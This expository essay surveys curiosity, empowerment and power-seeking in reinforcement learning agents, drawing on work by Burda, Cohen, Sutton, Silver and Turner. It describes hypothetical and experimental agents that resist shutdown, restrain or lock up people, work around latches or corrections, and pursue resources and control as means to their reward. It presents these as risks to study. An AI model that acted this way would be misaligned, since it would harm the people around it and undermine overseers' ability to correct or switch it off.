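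The curious agents outscored randomly acting ones in 70 per cent of the Atari games when they used random features, and in 75 per cent when they used features learned by guessing actions. In Super Mario Bros., an agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking. When curious agents controlled both paddles in Pong, they played longer and longer rallies, until the game's emulator malfunctioned and stopped responding to them.

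The agents also learned to avoid dying. Burda and colleagues explain that death sent the agents back to the start of the game, which they had seen many times and could predict well. In Breakout, a long rally leaves a complicated pattern of bricks, while losing all lives brings back the familiar full wall. Nobody had rewarded survival, so this is a simple case of self-preservation as a means to another end.

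The explanation fits the formula well, but it also implies that this kind of self-preservation depends heavily on what happens after the agent dies. If each death had sent the agent to a new level, curiosity would have rewarded dying. Restarting agents in unfamiliar places would directly test the explanation.

The design of the games may also partly explain the high scores. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers lead players from one novelty to the next, so an agent that seeks novelty will often advance. Flats and offices are not designed this way. Even in some games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, the agent could do worse than random play, because exploration had little to do with the score or because the agent explored badly.

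### Keys, skulls and lasers

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player explores rooms full of obstacles and enemies, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. Earlier agents without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state had found about half of the 24 rooms on the first level. Burda and colleagues trained agents with random network distillation as their only reward. These agents consistently found more than half of the rooms, and one run found 21. With the game score added to the reward, the best agent often found 22 rooms and occasionally completed the level.

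The agents without the game score still learned to collect some of the game's rewards, such as the key that opens a door, because they needed them to reach new rooms. In the setting that explored the most rooms, four out of five runs reached a best average return of 6,700 points, but the agents didn't keep this up because handling the same objects soon became repetitive. The key was useful to a curious agent as a means of reaching new rooms, so the agent had no reason to hoard keys once the doors led to nothing new.

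The researchers counted the agent's future curiosity rewards even after a "game over". They gave the example of a player named Alice, who attempts a difficult jump to reach a suspected secret room. If she treated failure as the end of everything, she might never try, but she loses only the time it takes to play back to the same place. The researchers did cut off future rewards from the game score at a "game over", because otherwise an agent could collect an early reward, die on purpose and collect it again.

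The trained agents took risks that a cautious player would avoid. They jumped back and forth over a moving skull, moved between laser gates, and got on and off disappearing bridges. The intrinsic reward probably explains this behavior. During one game, the reward rose sharply when the agent lost a life, narrowly escaped an enemy, or passed a difficult obstacle. An agent rarely experiences such moments, so they stay unfamiliar for longer than standing in an empty room.

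The study of 54 environments found that curious agents avoided death, which is compatible with an agent approaching the skull. Restarting returns the agent to familiar scenes, which earn less curiosity reward than a near miss, so it does best by approaching the skull and surviving. A curious agent can therefore seek out danger even while it avoids dying. This behaviour is harmless in a video game with unlimited restarts, but it would be harmful if the unfamiliar danger were a gas stove.

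### A theorem about traps

Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that an agent can get from any state to any other, so every mistake is reversible. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, dropped that assumption and studied what happens to an agent that explores enough to guarantee that it eventually acts well.

Their main theorem concerns agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal. This means that, in every environment that a computer could simulate, with probability 1,

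*V*\*(*h*) − *V*^π(*h*) → 0

as time goes on. Here *h* is everything that has happened so far, *V*^π is the value of the agent's policy from that point, and *V*\* is the highest value that any policy could achieve from there. This is a weaker demand than it may appear. A robot at the bottom of the stairs with a broken wheel meets it if no policy could do better with a broken wheel.

The theorem also assumes that the agent's actual environment has no "heaven", meaning no way to reach near-maximal reward that lasts forever. Rewards lie between 0 and 1.

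Under these assumptions, every conceivable event either happens or becomes inaccessible, with probability 1. An event is accessible if the agent keeps returning to some recognisable situation from which a fixed course of action would cause the event with at least some minimum probability. The theorem applies equally to the agent's destruction and to the robot setting fire to the flat.

The proof relies on the fact that the agent can never rule out that an action which has failed before would succeed next time. Suppose the robot has climbed onto the balcony rail three times, found nothing good there and stopped trying. Its evidence also fits a world where the first three climbs go the same way but a fourth would bring maximal reward forever. A computer could simulate that world, so the agent's guarantee has to cover it. If the robot never climbs again, it will fall short of the optimum in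 that world forever. So it has to climb a fourth time, and the same reasoning then requires a fifth. Cohen and colleagues show that such an agent tries every computable course of action infinitely often, in every recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

If each attempt has a probability of at least ε of destroying the robot, the robot's chance of surviving *k* separate attempts is at most (1 − ε)^*k*. If ε is one in a thousand, this upper limit is about 37 per cent after 1,000 attempts and one in 22,000 after 10,000. It approaches zero as the number of attempts grows.

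The robot could avoid this only if it could no longer reach anything that would destroy it, for example because it had locked itself in a room with nothing dangerous in it. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent "incapacitated", because in the real world, being unable to destroy itself would mean giving up a great many abilities. The theorem therefore implies that the agent will fall into any trap that stays within reach, but not necessarily into every trap that exists.

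The guarantee makes the agent reckless. An agent that simply maximises expected reward may stop exploring, as an example from Cohen and colleagues shows. One button always gives a reward of 0.5. Another gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is a 50 per cent chance that it will never work. The discount is 0.9, and the agent assigns a 25 per cent probability to the unknown button already working. Pressing it once at the start is worth 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.9 × 0.5 ≈ 0.59, on a scale where pressing the safe button forever is worth 0.5. If the unknown button still fails at step 100, the probability that it will never work rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent sticks with the safe button. It may miss the higher reward, but the same reasoning would also keep it off the balcony rail.

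No one has shown that the curious agents in the Atari experiments are asymptotically optimal, and practical neural networks almost certainly aren't. The theorem also puts no limit on when the disaster happens, so it could be a million years away. The theorem is more relevant to the theoretical agents that Cohen and colleagues discuss, two of which explore by seeking the largest expected gain in information. These agents explore less and less often but still try everything infinitely often. An agent that explores throughout one continuous life, as the Alberta researchers intend, would at least lack the restarts that let agents in Montezuma's Revenge be reckless with little consequence.

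### Paying for control

Empowerment rewards an agent for having control, whereas most game-playing agents seek control only if it leads to reward. In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for one measure that could apply to any animal or machine. Their first examples were sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. They argued that having more of these gives an individual more options and more potential for influence.

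Their measure treats the agent's actions as messages and its later sensor readings as what arrives. Empowerment is the capacity of that channel, meaning the largest amount of information that the actions could carry into the readings:

𝔈 = max over *p*(*a*) of *I*(*A*; *S*)

*A* is a sequence of *n* actions, *S* is the sensor reading after the last one, and *p*(*a*) is the probability of choosing each sequence. The mutual information *I*(*A*; *S*) is the number of bits by which knowing the actions reduces uncertainty about the reading. Because the formula takes the maximum over *p*(*a*), it measures how much the agent could affect the reading, regardless of what it actually does.

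In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the field, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) show that in a world without chance, empowerment equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of different sensor readings the agent can bring about. Suppose a robot on a grid senses only its own position and can move in four directions or stay put. It has 25 two-step action sequences, but many of them end in the same cell.

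| Robot's position | Cells it can reach in two steps | Empowerment in bits |
|---|---|---|
| In the open | 13 | 3.70 |
| Against a straight wall | 9 | 3.17 |
| In a corner | 6 | 2.58 |
| In a sealed cell | 1 | 0 |

An agent with this reward would leave the corner for the open floor and avoid the sealed cell. Once in the open, it could stay still, because it is rewarded for having options even if it doesn't use them.

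Empowerment falls when the outcomes of actions depend partly on chance. A light switch that always works gives the robot 1 bit of control over the light. If the switch does the opposite of what the robot intends one time in ten, that falls to 0.53 bits, and if the switch has no effect on the light, it falls to 0. The television in the maze therefore doesn't attract this agent, since changing to a random channel gives it no control over the picture. A remote control that reliably selects one of eight channels would give it 3 bits of control.

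Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a complement to curiosity, because an agent rewarded only for empowerment has no reason to explore an unfamiliar place where it has many options. They also point out that death is equivalent to zero empowerment, so the reward itself gives the agent a reason to avoid dying. In the Atari experiments, self-preservation instead depended on restarts being dull.

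Because empowerment rewards control directly, experiments with it are poor evidence that agents with other goals would seek control. If a robot trained this way accumulates keys, tools or money, it is doing what its designer rewards it for. The experiments can still show how an agent behaves once it has a drive for control. Alexander Turner's measure of power belongs to a different, better-known argument, which predicts that agents will seek options because options help with most goals.

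### How far the control extends

An agent rewarded for empowerment need not seek control over everything, because empowerment counts only influence that the agent can sense. Klyubin and colleagues give the example of a person who can unknowingly make a particular neuron fire. A neurosurgeon might see that as control, but it doesn't add to the person's empowerment if the person never perceives the result. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) makes the choice of what counts explicit, with a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future the agent tries to control. A designer could restrict the sensor to the position of a robot's own arm.

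The number of steps an agent looks ahead also matters. A bank account adds nothing to the reward of a robot that looks only two steps ahead. With a longer horizon, the reward would reflect the account's uses, but the number of action sequences grows exponentially. With five actions, there are 25 sequences of two steps, nearly 10 million of ten and about 95 trillion of twenty. Larger systems therefore rely on approximations. The short horizons in the experiments may be one reason the agents sought open floor rather than distant resources.

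An agent could also increase its empowerment without moving, by modifying its sensors and actuators, as Klyubin and colleagues note. They studied this by evolving the sensors and actuators of a simulated agent in an infinite grid world. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) applied empowerment to agents that alter their surroundings. A household robot with this reward might therefore fit itself with a longer arm or remove a door in its way.

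In simulations with several agents, *Empowerment and State-dependent Noise* found that interacting with an unpredictable agent lowered the empowerment of the agent trying to maximise it. The maximising agents learned to keep their distance, and so avoided collisions without being told to. That is considerate behaviour, but the same reward would also give a robot a reason to lock an unpredictable person in a room, if it could, whenever this made more of its future controllable.

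*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (2025) helps to explain why. It defines plasticity, roughly, as how much a system's observations can influence what it does, and proves that an agent's empowerment equals its environment's plasticity and that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment. For a robot in a family home, the environment includes the family, so one way for the robot to have more influence is for the family's behaviour to depend more on what the robot does.

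### Giving the control to someone else

Some researchers have tried to make empowerment rewards safer by rewarding an assistant for a person's empowerment instead of its own. The assistant then doesn't need to guess what the person wants. It can open doors and clear paths, and let the person choose where to go. Studies from 2020 to 2024 found that this produced helpful assistants, but only when one person was present or the other people were opponents.

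Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *When Empowerment Disempowers*, added a bystander to grid worlds with a user and an assistant. The user and the bystander each receive a reward for reaching a goal, and they don't compete, since both can stand on the goal at once. The assistant knows neither person's goal and receives a reward only for the user's influence over where the user will end up. Since it doesn't know how the user behaves, it estimates this influence as if the user moved at random.

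In one layout, a box stands in a narrow hallway. The assistant learned to free the user by pushing the box aside, which blocked the bystander's way out. It could have helped the user just as much by moving out of the way and leaving the box alone. Its reward didn't account for the bystander, so it never pulled the box back.

The researchers tried three other versions. In one, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them, which made it less useful to the user but about as harmful to the bystander. In another, it had no body and could move any box on the grid. In the last, it could also freeze the bystander for four steps, and it did so more often as training went on. As the freezing increased, the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell. The results held for empowerment and for three related measures, such as the number of places the user could reach.

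In the freezing experiment, the assistant learned to restrain one person because that gave another more options. It got no reward for having power itself, and nobody trained it to restrain people. Rewarding an agent for a person's control instead of its own therefore doesn't stop it from taking control away from someone else.

Yang and colleagues then generated 110 variations of the hallway layout, and the assistant disempowered the bystander in 106. In the other four, the goal was in the hallway and prevented the assistant from pushing the box into the bystander's way. This result is weak evidence about assistants in general, because the variations differed only in where the key and the goal were. The researchers designed the layout by hand, started the user trapped in a corner, and note that the effect requires a bottleneck. Homes have many bottlenecks, such as bathrooms and front doors,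 but the experiment doesn't show how often an assistant would obstruct them.

Rewarding the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment worked better than the researchers expected. In the 106 layouts where the original assistant had harmed the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user reached the goal less often and earned significantly less reward, while the bystander earned more. One person's assistant may therefore have to serve that person less well to avoid harming others, at least if it doesn't know what any of them want.

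Part of the difficulty is that a person's empowerment depends on what the assistant will do next. A robot that ignored the person could leave every door open and still give them no influence over its behaviour. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) builds this dependence into the definition by calculating the person's influence for a given robot policy. It also lets the person react to events along the way and counts the whole path, not just the end point. In the open grid, all 25 two-step sequences would then count as different, which raises the empowerment from 3.70 to 4.64 bits. The paper keeps the total in bits to compare it with log₂ *N*, the information needed to single out one of *N* equally likely goals. For example, a person would need 4 bits to indicate one of 16 goals.

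## The case that self-set subtasks stay subordinate to the reward

A robot with an empowerment reward pursues a kind of control from the start, whereas an OaK agent sets itself subtasks to help it earn a reward that comes from elsewhere. If its subtasks stay in that role, the agent can invent thousands of them and still have only one final goal. This is the most reassuring view of self-set goals, and it follows fairly directly from Sutton's design, although he and his colleagues present the relevant features mainly as ways to plan efficiently.

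### One goal, many subtasks

The argument starts from what Sutton calls the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes "can be well thought of as maximization" of the expected total of one number that the agent receives. Taha's *Unraveling the reward hypothesis* dates it to 2004. The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says the AI industry has "lost its way"* lists it among OaK's three core principles.

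Sutton and colleagues' proposed design should keep subtasks subordinate to the main reward. Each subtask's objective includes any reward lost along the way, the planner ignores the subtask's bonus, and the agent eventually deletes options that planning never uses. A subtask such as opening the kitchen door therefore survives only if it helps the robot earn the main reward.

In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton explained how short-term aims can get their worth from a distant goal. A chess agent gets its reward for winning, which may be many moves away. Its value function predicts the result, and capturing a piece raises that prediction, which immediately reinforces the capture. Sutton applied the same account to someone who hopes to make a fortune from a startup in ten years and feels rewarded by each sign of progress.

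Suppose the agent puts its chance of winning at 50 per cent. The figure rises to 70 when it captures a knight, falls to 40 when it loses its queen, and becomes 100 when it wins anyway. The changes are +20, −30 and +60, which add up to 50. In general, if *V*₀ is the first prediction and *V*_n is the actual result,

(*V*₁ − *V*₀) + (*V*₂ − *V*₁) + … + (*V*_n − *V*_{n−1}) = *V*_n − *V*₀

The intermediate predictions cancel out as long as the value function doesn't change during the game. The agent can't make a net gain by collecting pieces for their own sake, because by the end of the game it loses any gain that didn't help it win.

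DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero behaved as this account would predict. Sutton told Patel he was impressed that it would sacrifice pieces for a better position and wait patiently for the benefit. Pieces usually help to win, but AlphaZero gave them up when something else helped more. Chess is a favourable case, though, because AlphaZero was given the rules, each game ended with an unambiguous result, and the program didn't have to invent subtasks. A household robot would have to learn its model of the flat, and it could overestimate the value of an open door for a long time.

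Sutton also called the reward function "arbitrary". It might be winning for a chess player or nuts for a squirrel. He thought it should include a component for the agent's growing understanding of its environment, which he described as a kind of intrinsic motivation. Understanding would then be part of the final goal, so the robot might leave a room untidy to study the washing machine, even if what it learned never helped it to tidy. Its subtasks would still serve the total reward, but that reward would no longer measure only what the family wanted.

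### Abilities that serve the reward

In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton (2021) extend the argument from subtasks to intelligence as a whole. They propose that knowledge, perception, language, social intelligence and other abilities all arise because they help an agent maximise reward in a complex environment. On this view, the agent does not need a separate objective for each ability.

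Their first example is a squirrel that acts to reduce its hunger. To do so, it has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them, and bluff about the location so that others don't steal them. Their second is a kitchen robot that is rewarded for cleanliness. To maximise its reward, it has to tell clean utensils from dirty ones, predict mess from conversation, and encourage young children to make less mess.

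The best evidence Silver and colleagues offer is from the board game Go. Researchers had worked separately on openings, tactics and endgames, then struggled to combine them. AlphaZero received a reward only for winning and learned all of these together. Silver and colleagues concede that such games are far narrower than the natural world. They conjecture that powerful agents learning by trial and error would develop general intelligence in a rich enough environment, but offer no guarantee about how much experience this would take.

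"Reward is enough" also suggests that almost any reward might lead an agent to develop a wide range of abilities. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it may need to understand tides, persuade people to help, use vehicles, quarry and shape new pebbles, invent technology, or build a corporation.

Silver and colleagues hope that very different rewards will lead agents to the same abilities, much as Omohundro and Bostrom warned that very different goals would lead agents to the same means. The two claims overlap only partly. A robot can improve its eyesight or memory without taking anything from anyone, but a quarry uses land, and a corporation employs people and competes for money. Silver and colleagues also expect an agent to earn more reward if it can "anticipate and influence the behaviour of other agents", and they mention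 bluffing and hiding information as skills it may need. They don't discuss whether these means would be safe.

The pebble collector is a thought experiment, so it is weak evidence that any real agent would found a company. An agent that plans only an hour ahead would probably just walk along the beach. But anyone who expects general intelligence to emerge because it helps an agent collect pebbles needs a further reason to think that the same agent would not turn to a quarry for more of them.

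In their reply, *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2022) object to relying on a single number for reward. This matters for the subordination argument because the planner needs a common scale to rank its options. If an agent had separate rewards for tidiness and safety, with no fixed way to weigh one against the other, keeping subtasks subordinate to the reward would not determine which of the two the planner should prefer.

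### What the reward leaves out

Suppose two children live in the robot's flat and make a mess about as fast as the robot can clear it up. On average, two of the four rooms are tidy, so the robot earns a reward of 120 in an hour. It then learns an option for locking the children in the hall, which lets it keep all four rooms tidy and earn 240.

The option meets every condition of the subordination argument, yet the robot has still locked two children in the hall. The option's subtask counts any reward the robot loses on the way to the lock. The planner chooses the option because it earns more of the main reward, and the agent never deletes it because the planner uses it every day. The robot locks doors only as a means to that reward and would leave them open if the children moved out.

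Reward-respecting subtasks penalise only what the reward penalises. In the two-room experiment, the agent avoided the grey field because the researchers had attached a penalty to it. The kitchen robot in *Reward is enough* encourages children to be tidier, but locking them in the hall would also lead to cleaner rooms. If the robot is rewarded for cleanliness alone, whichever method works better earns more reward, and the children's distress carries no penalty unless someone adds one.

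If the design works as intended, the subtasks don't add a final goal that competes with the reward. But the agent may still choose harmful means, and the reward may be a poor measure of what people want. Keeping the subtasks subordinate would make a badly chosen reward worse in one respect, because the agent would use every skill it acquired to pursue it.

The design might also not work as intended. For example, a practice rule could let the door subtask override the planner, or training could turn a means into an end, as when someone takes up football to get fit and ends up playing for its own sake.

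### Rewards that users can adjust

Silver and Sutton (2025) propose a way of correcting a bad reward in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, a preprint of a book chapter. They predict that agents will soon learn mostly from long streams of their own experience, and they want the rewards to be "grounded", which means that they measure what happens after the agent acts. For example, an assistant that suggests a cake recipe would learn from whether the user found the cake tasty. An expert who only read the recipe might reject a good idea that no human had thought of, and the agent would then never discover it.

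A single grounded signal can't capture what every user of a general assistant wants, so Silver and Sutton suggest that a neural network could compute the reward. The network would take in the agent's interactions with the user and the world, then choose or combine signals to suit the user's goal. The reward might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fitter, or on exam results for one who wants to learn Spanish. The user would also report how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network.

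Here is an invented example, in which a fitness assistant's reward is the user's daily steps in thousands plus a weight times their hours of sleep:

| Advice | Steps (thousands) | Hours of sleep | Reward with a sleep weight of 1 | Reward with a sleep weight of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk late at night | 20 | 5 | 25 | 40 |
| Walk in the daytime | 10 | 8 | 18 | 42 |

With a weight of 1, the assistant recommends walking late at night. The user complains of exhaustion, the feedback raises the weight to 4, and the assistant switches to daytime walks. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. The agent maximises the current reward at the lower level, while the system adjusts that reward at the upper level to maximise the user's satisfaction. They hope a small amount of human feedback could guide a large amount of autonomous learning this way.

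Subordination would be an advantage because people could correct the reward and leave the agent to reorganise its subtasks. If each subtask were a final goal, people would have to find and correct them one by one.

The reorganisation would take time. Suppose an OaK agent had learned to make paperclips, and users then removed paperclips from its reward. Because bonuses come from past weights, the paperclip feature could keep its old bonus, and the agent could keep improving its option for making paperclips. The planner should stop choosing that option once the value function reflected the new reward, but nobody has tested how long this would take in a complete OaK agent.

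Silver and Sutton use paperclips as an example. They suggest that signs of human concern could change the reward before paperclip production used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise them when somebody games the system, and they acknowledge that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". The comparison is reasonable for an assistant that gives bad fitness advice, but less reassuring for a very capable agent. An employee who games a sales target can rarely stop the manager from changing it, whereas such an agent might be able to stop people from changing its reward.

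The proposal depends on people noticing a problem while they can still correct it. Yet Silver and Sutton expect people to have fewer chances to intervene when agents act on their own for long periods, and they say that moving away from human data may make agents harder to interpret. They also note that the time needed for physical experience may slow progress, since even a drug designed by AI needs trials that can't be finished overnight. This delay would help less with agents that work entirely on computers.

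They also expect an experiential agent to notice when it is causing distress and change its behaviour, and to learn to work around malfunctioning hardware. Both would be useful, but both depend on the reward. If the robot is rewarded for tidy rooms, it has as much reason to open a latch that the family fitted on purpose as to work around a broken motor. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes accepts the forecast about agents that learn from experience but disputes the plan for steering them.

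The choice of reward signal can also make resources part of the final goal. Silver and Sutton list profit, sales and income among possible reward signals. An agent that maximised its owner's profit would seek money without having to learn that money was useful for something else.

### Sutton on goals and human control

Sutton's optimism about AI extends beyond the claim that subtasks stay subordinate to the reward. In the Alberta Plan, he and his colleagues say they firmly believe that creating more complex and far-sighted minds "will overall be good for the world", but they don't argue for this belief. They add that the consequences are hard to foresee and that people could abuse any powerful technology.

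Sutton doesn't consider an agent without goals a safer alternative, because he thinks it wouldn't be intelligent. He told Patel that having a goal is "the essence of intelligence". When Patel suggested giving AI systems robust, steerable and prosocial values, much as parents try to give their children good values, Sutton asked whether there were any universal values everyone could agree on. He thought it "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future develop in one's own preferred way, since other people would want something different. He said that change should be voluntary and nobody should impose it on people, but he didn't explain how to ensure this.

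In the same interview, Sutton described how an agent could acquire goals it hadn't set itself. An AI might send a copy of itself to learn about something far away, then merge what the copy had learned into its own mind. He warned that the imported knowledge could contain "hidden goals" and change the original agent. The subordination argument doesn't cover this case, because it concerns subtasks that an agent builds and its planner then tests.

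Since founding Oak Lab, Sutton has rejected the idea that its success would make humans irrelevant. He told Sequoia Capital that the world would become more interesting for people and that many minds would share a single design. He said his biggest ambition was a mind that keeps its knowledge coherent instead of "drifting off into crazy land". Coherence would make an agent's beliefs more reliable, but a robot with perfectly coherent beliefs could still have a reward that ignores the children in the hall. Sutton and his interviewers didn't discuss how people would control such agents.

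Sutton does expect AI to become powerful. He told Patel that humanity has no unified view of how to run the world, that researchers will work out how intelligence works, and that they won't stop at the human level. Over time, he argued, the most intelligent things will inevitably gain resources and power, so AI or augmented humans will succeed us. He thinks this could turn out well or badly and encourages people to be positive about it. His prediction could hold even if subtasks stay subordinate, since an agent can gain a great deal of power while pursuing a single reward.

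## The case that such agents would seek resources and control

Robots with quite different rewards may need many of the same things. Omohundro and Bostrom's convergence argument starts from this observation. If they are right, an agent will tend to seek resources and control because these help it earn its reward, even if all its subtasks still serve that reward.

### The argument, premise by premise

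Suppose a household robot receives reward only for healthy house plants. The argument needs four premises to get from there to money and influence:

1. The agent chooses its actions for their expected effect on its goal.
2. Some means, such as energy, money, information and staying switched on, help with almost any goal.
3. The agent can discover this and is able to obtain those means.
4. Obtaining them doesn't cost the agent more, in terms of its own goal, than they are worth.

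If all four hold, the agent will try to obtain these means whatever its final goal is.

The second premise is the thesis itself. Bostrom's wording, quoted in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019), requires the means to help with "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". This allows exceptions, such as a robot whose goal is to switch itself off. The third premise depends on the agent's ability and opportunity. A chess program would play better with more computers, but it can only move chess pieces. Omohundro's proviso, "unless explicitly counteracted", applies to the fourth premise. A locked door, a penalty, or a reward that already reflects the family's wishes could make the extra money not worth getting.

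For an agent to come into conflict with people, it must also want resources that they are using. A robot that earns money to buy its own fertiliser may harm nobody, but one that diverts the family's drinking water does. Turner and colleagues recall an extreme case from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which an agent given the task of proving a famous mathematical conjecture might turn the planet and everyone on it into computers.

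### What planning with options adds

An Alberta-type agent meets the first premise by design, because its planner scores every option by the main reward. Its options also make the third premise more plausible. A robot that plans one motor command at a time cannot plan far enough ahead to order a spare battery, but one that has learned "order something online" as an option can treat the purchase as a single step.

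Suppose ordering the spare battery takes 20 minutes and then saves 30 minutes of charging every day. The order wastes time if the robot plans only an hour ahead, but gains 190 minutes if it plans a week ahead. To choose the order, the robot needs only a model of what a second battery would let it do, without any special liking for batteries.

The Alberta researchers also plan to replace discounting with the average reward, which would make the agent very patient. If a one-off effort costs *C* in lost reward and then raises the reward by *g* per minute forever, the average over *n* minutes changes by

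*g* − *C*/*n*

which approaches *g* as *n* grows. Any lasting gain therefore outweighs any one-off cost in the end. A robot that averages 2 per minute would give up a week's reward, 20,160 in total, to average 2.01 afterwards, although it would take nearly four years to recover the loss. With a discount of 0.99 per minute, it would refuse, because reward a week away would count for almost nothing. No real agent could predict a gain of half a per cent that far ahead, so errors in its model would limit its patience in practice. But the design itself sets no limit on how long an investment in resources may take to pay off.

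### Power as average attainable value

Some researchers have dismissed these concerns as treating machines like people. Turner and colleagues asked whether power-seeking would follow from the structure of the agent's environment, without any human-like instinct. They studied optimal policies, which collect as much reward as possible, in environments that have finitely many states and that the agent can observe completely.

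They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state, one picks a reward function at random, works out the most reward that an agent could collect from that state, and averages the result over all the reward functions one might have picked:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*\*_R(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*_R(*s*) is the highest value any policy can achieve from state *s* under reward function *R*, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the discounted total into an average per step.

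Suppose each place in the flat has its own reward per minute, picked uniformly at random between 0 and 1. A robot locked in a cupboard collects the cupboard's reward forever, so its power is the average of that reward, 1/2. If it could choose between two rooms and stay in the better one, its power would be 2/3, and with *n* rooms it would be *n*/(*n* + 1).

Empowerment also increases with the number of rooms, but much faster than power does. Going from 10 rooms to 20 adds one bit of empowerment, while power rises only from 0.91 to 0.95, because the best of ten rooms is usually already good. Power is also only a measure that the researcher uses. The agent receives no reward for having power, so if it seeks power, it does so as a means to something else.

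### One outcome against three

Now suppose the robot stands between two doors. The left door leads into the cupboard and locks behind it. The right door leads to a hall, from which the robot can go to the kitchen, the bedroom or the study and stay there. The rewards for the cupboard, kitchen, bedroom and study are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The robot is given all four rewards and maximizes only its long-run average reward, so passing through the hall doesn't affect its choice.

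Each of the four places is equally likely to have the highest reward. Three of them are on the right, so the right door is best with probability 3/4. It also leads to more power. The best of three rewards is below *x* with probability *x*³, so its average is

∫₀¹ (1 − *x*³) d*x* = 3/4

compared with 1/2 for the cupboard.

The result doesn't depend on the rewards being uniformly distributed. Any four different numbers, such as 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, can be assigned to the four places in 24 ways. The cupboard gets the highest number in 6 of these and a place on the right gets it in the other 18, so the right door is again best in three quarters of cases.

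Turner and colleagues prove their theorems with this kind of symmetry. Whenever the cupboard is best, swapping its reward with the kitchen's makes the right door best. Different assignments remain different after the swap, so at least as many assignments favour the right door as the left. They compare this to a vote that the smaller set of outcomes can't win.

Swapping the cupboard's reward with one other room's shows only that avoiding the cupboard is optimal for at least half of the reward assignments. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli proved a stronger result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). The cupboard's reward can also be swapped with the bedroom's or the study's, so each assignment that favours the cupboard has three counterparts that don't. In a small world with one dead end and three other places to stay, avoiding the dead end is therefore optimal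 for at least three quarters of the rearrangements of every reward function.

An agent that is switched off for good can't reach any further situations. In the video game Pac-Man, ghosts can kill the player at once, but a surviving player can reach thousands of other final situations. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* suggests that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes immediate death optimal. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them, if they physically could.

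That conclusion is about far-sighted agents, which care only about their long-run average reward. Turner and colleagues also prove that keeping options open tends to be optimal at any discount between 0 and 1, but only in environments with stricter symmetries. In the example with the two doors, a robot that cared only about the next minute would compare the cupboard with the hall, and each would be equally likely to give more reward. The choice that gives more power is also not always optimal for more reward functions. Turner and colleagues describe a world where seeking power is not optimal for most reward functions, which can happen when a few of them gain a great deal from it and raise the average used to measure power.

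Keeping options open can also be harmless. By the same reasoning, most reward functions make it optimal for a robot not to break a vase straight away, since a broken vase leaves fewer possibilities. Turner and colleagues extrapolate from their results to conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at people's expense, but they say they don't yet understand formally when power-seeking would take power from others. The theorems therefore support the claim about avoiding shutdown more than the claim about taking resources from people.

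### From optimal agents to retargetable ones

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so Turner and Tadepalli looked for a weaker condition that would still produce the same tendency. The condition they found is retargetability, which roughly means that changing a setting can redirect the agent from one kind of outcome to another. The setting is usually the reward function, but it could be any input to the process that produces the behaviour.

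Let *A* be a small set of outcomes, *B* a larger one and θ the setting. The process is retargetable from *A* to *B* if some rearrangement φ turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*:

*p*(*A*|θ) > *p*(*B*|θ) implies *p*(*A*|φ·θ) < *p*(*B*|φ·θ)

If *n* rearrangements do this and never produce the same setting twice, then among all the rearrangements of any given setting, at least *n* times as many favour *B* as favour *A*.

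The condition is so weak that a machine without goals can meet it. One of Turner and Tadepalli's examples is a machine that takes a number from 1 to 6 and sends Pac-Man to his death only if the number is 1. A machine that always sends him to his death fails the condition, because changing the number makes no difference. The theorem applies to a trained agent even if it doesn't want reward, as long as training with a different reward function would have produced an agent that steers towards different outcomes.

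Turner and Tadepalli apply this to Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which curious agents explored many rooms. They trained no new agents, but reasoned about what various algorithms would learn under different rewards. The player starts with five possible actions, one of which is to climb down a ladder. A process that chooses its first action by how much reward each one earns will avoid the ladder under most reward settings, because four other actions could earn more.

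But if the ladder is the only way to survive, a process that chooses by final outcome will take it under most settings, because a living player can reach many more outcomes. The same theorem gives opposite predictions depending on whether the settings redirect the agent's actions or its final outcomes. The case for power-seeking therefore concerns agents that aim at final outcomes.

An agent's ability to explore determines how many outcomes it can aim at. Turner and Tadepalli imagine a reward for the items a player holds at the end, such as 5 for a sword and 2 for a key. The first room has a key, but the nearest sword is further on. The early algorithm DQN never learned to leave the first room, so no choice of item rewards could make it leave. An algorithm that can explore the next three rooms might stay in the first room if the key is worth more, but swapping the two values would make it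 go for the sword. Go-Explore, which was designed for games with rare rewards, can probably reach far more combinations of items.

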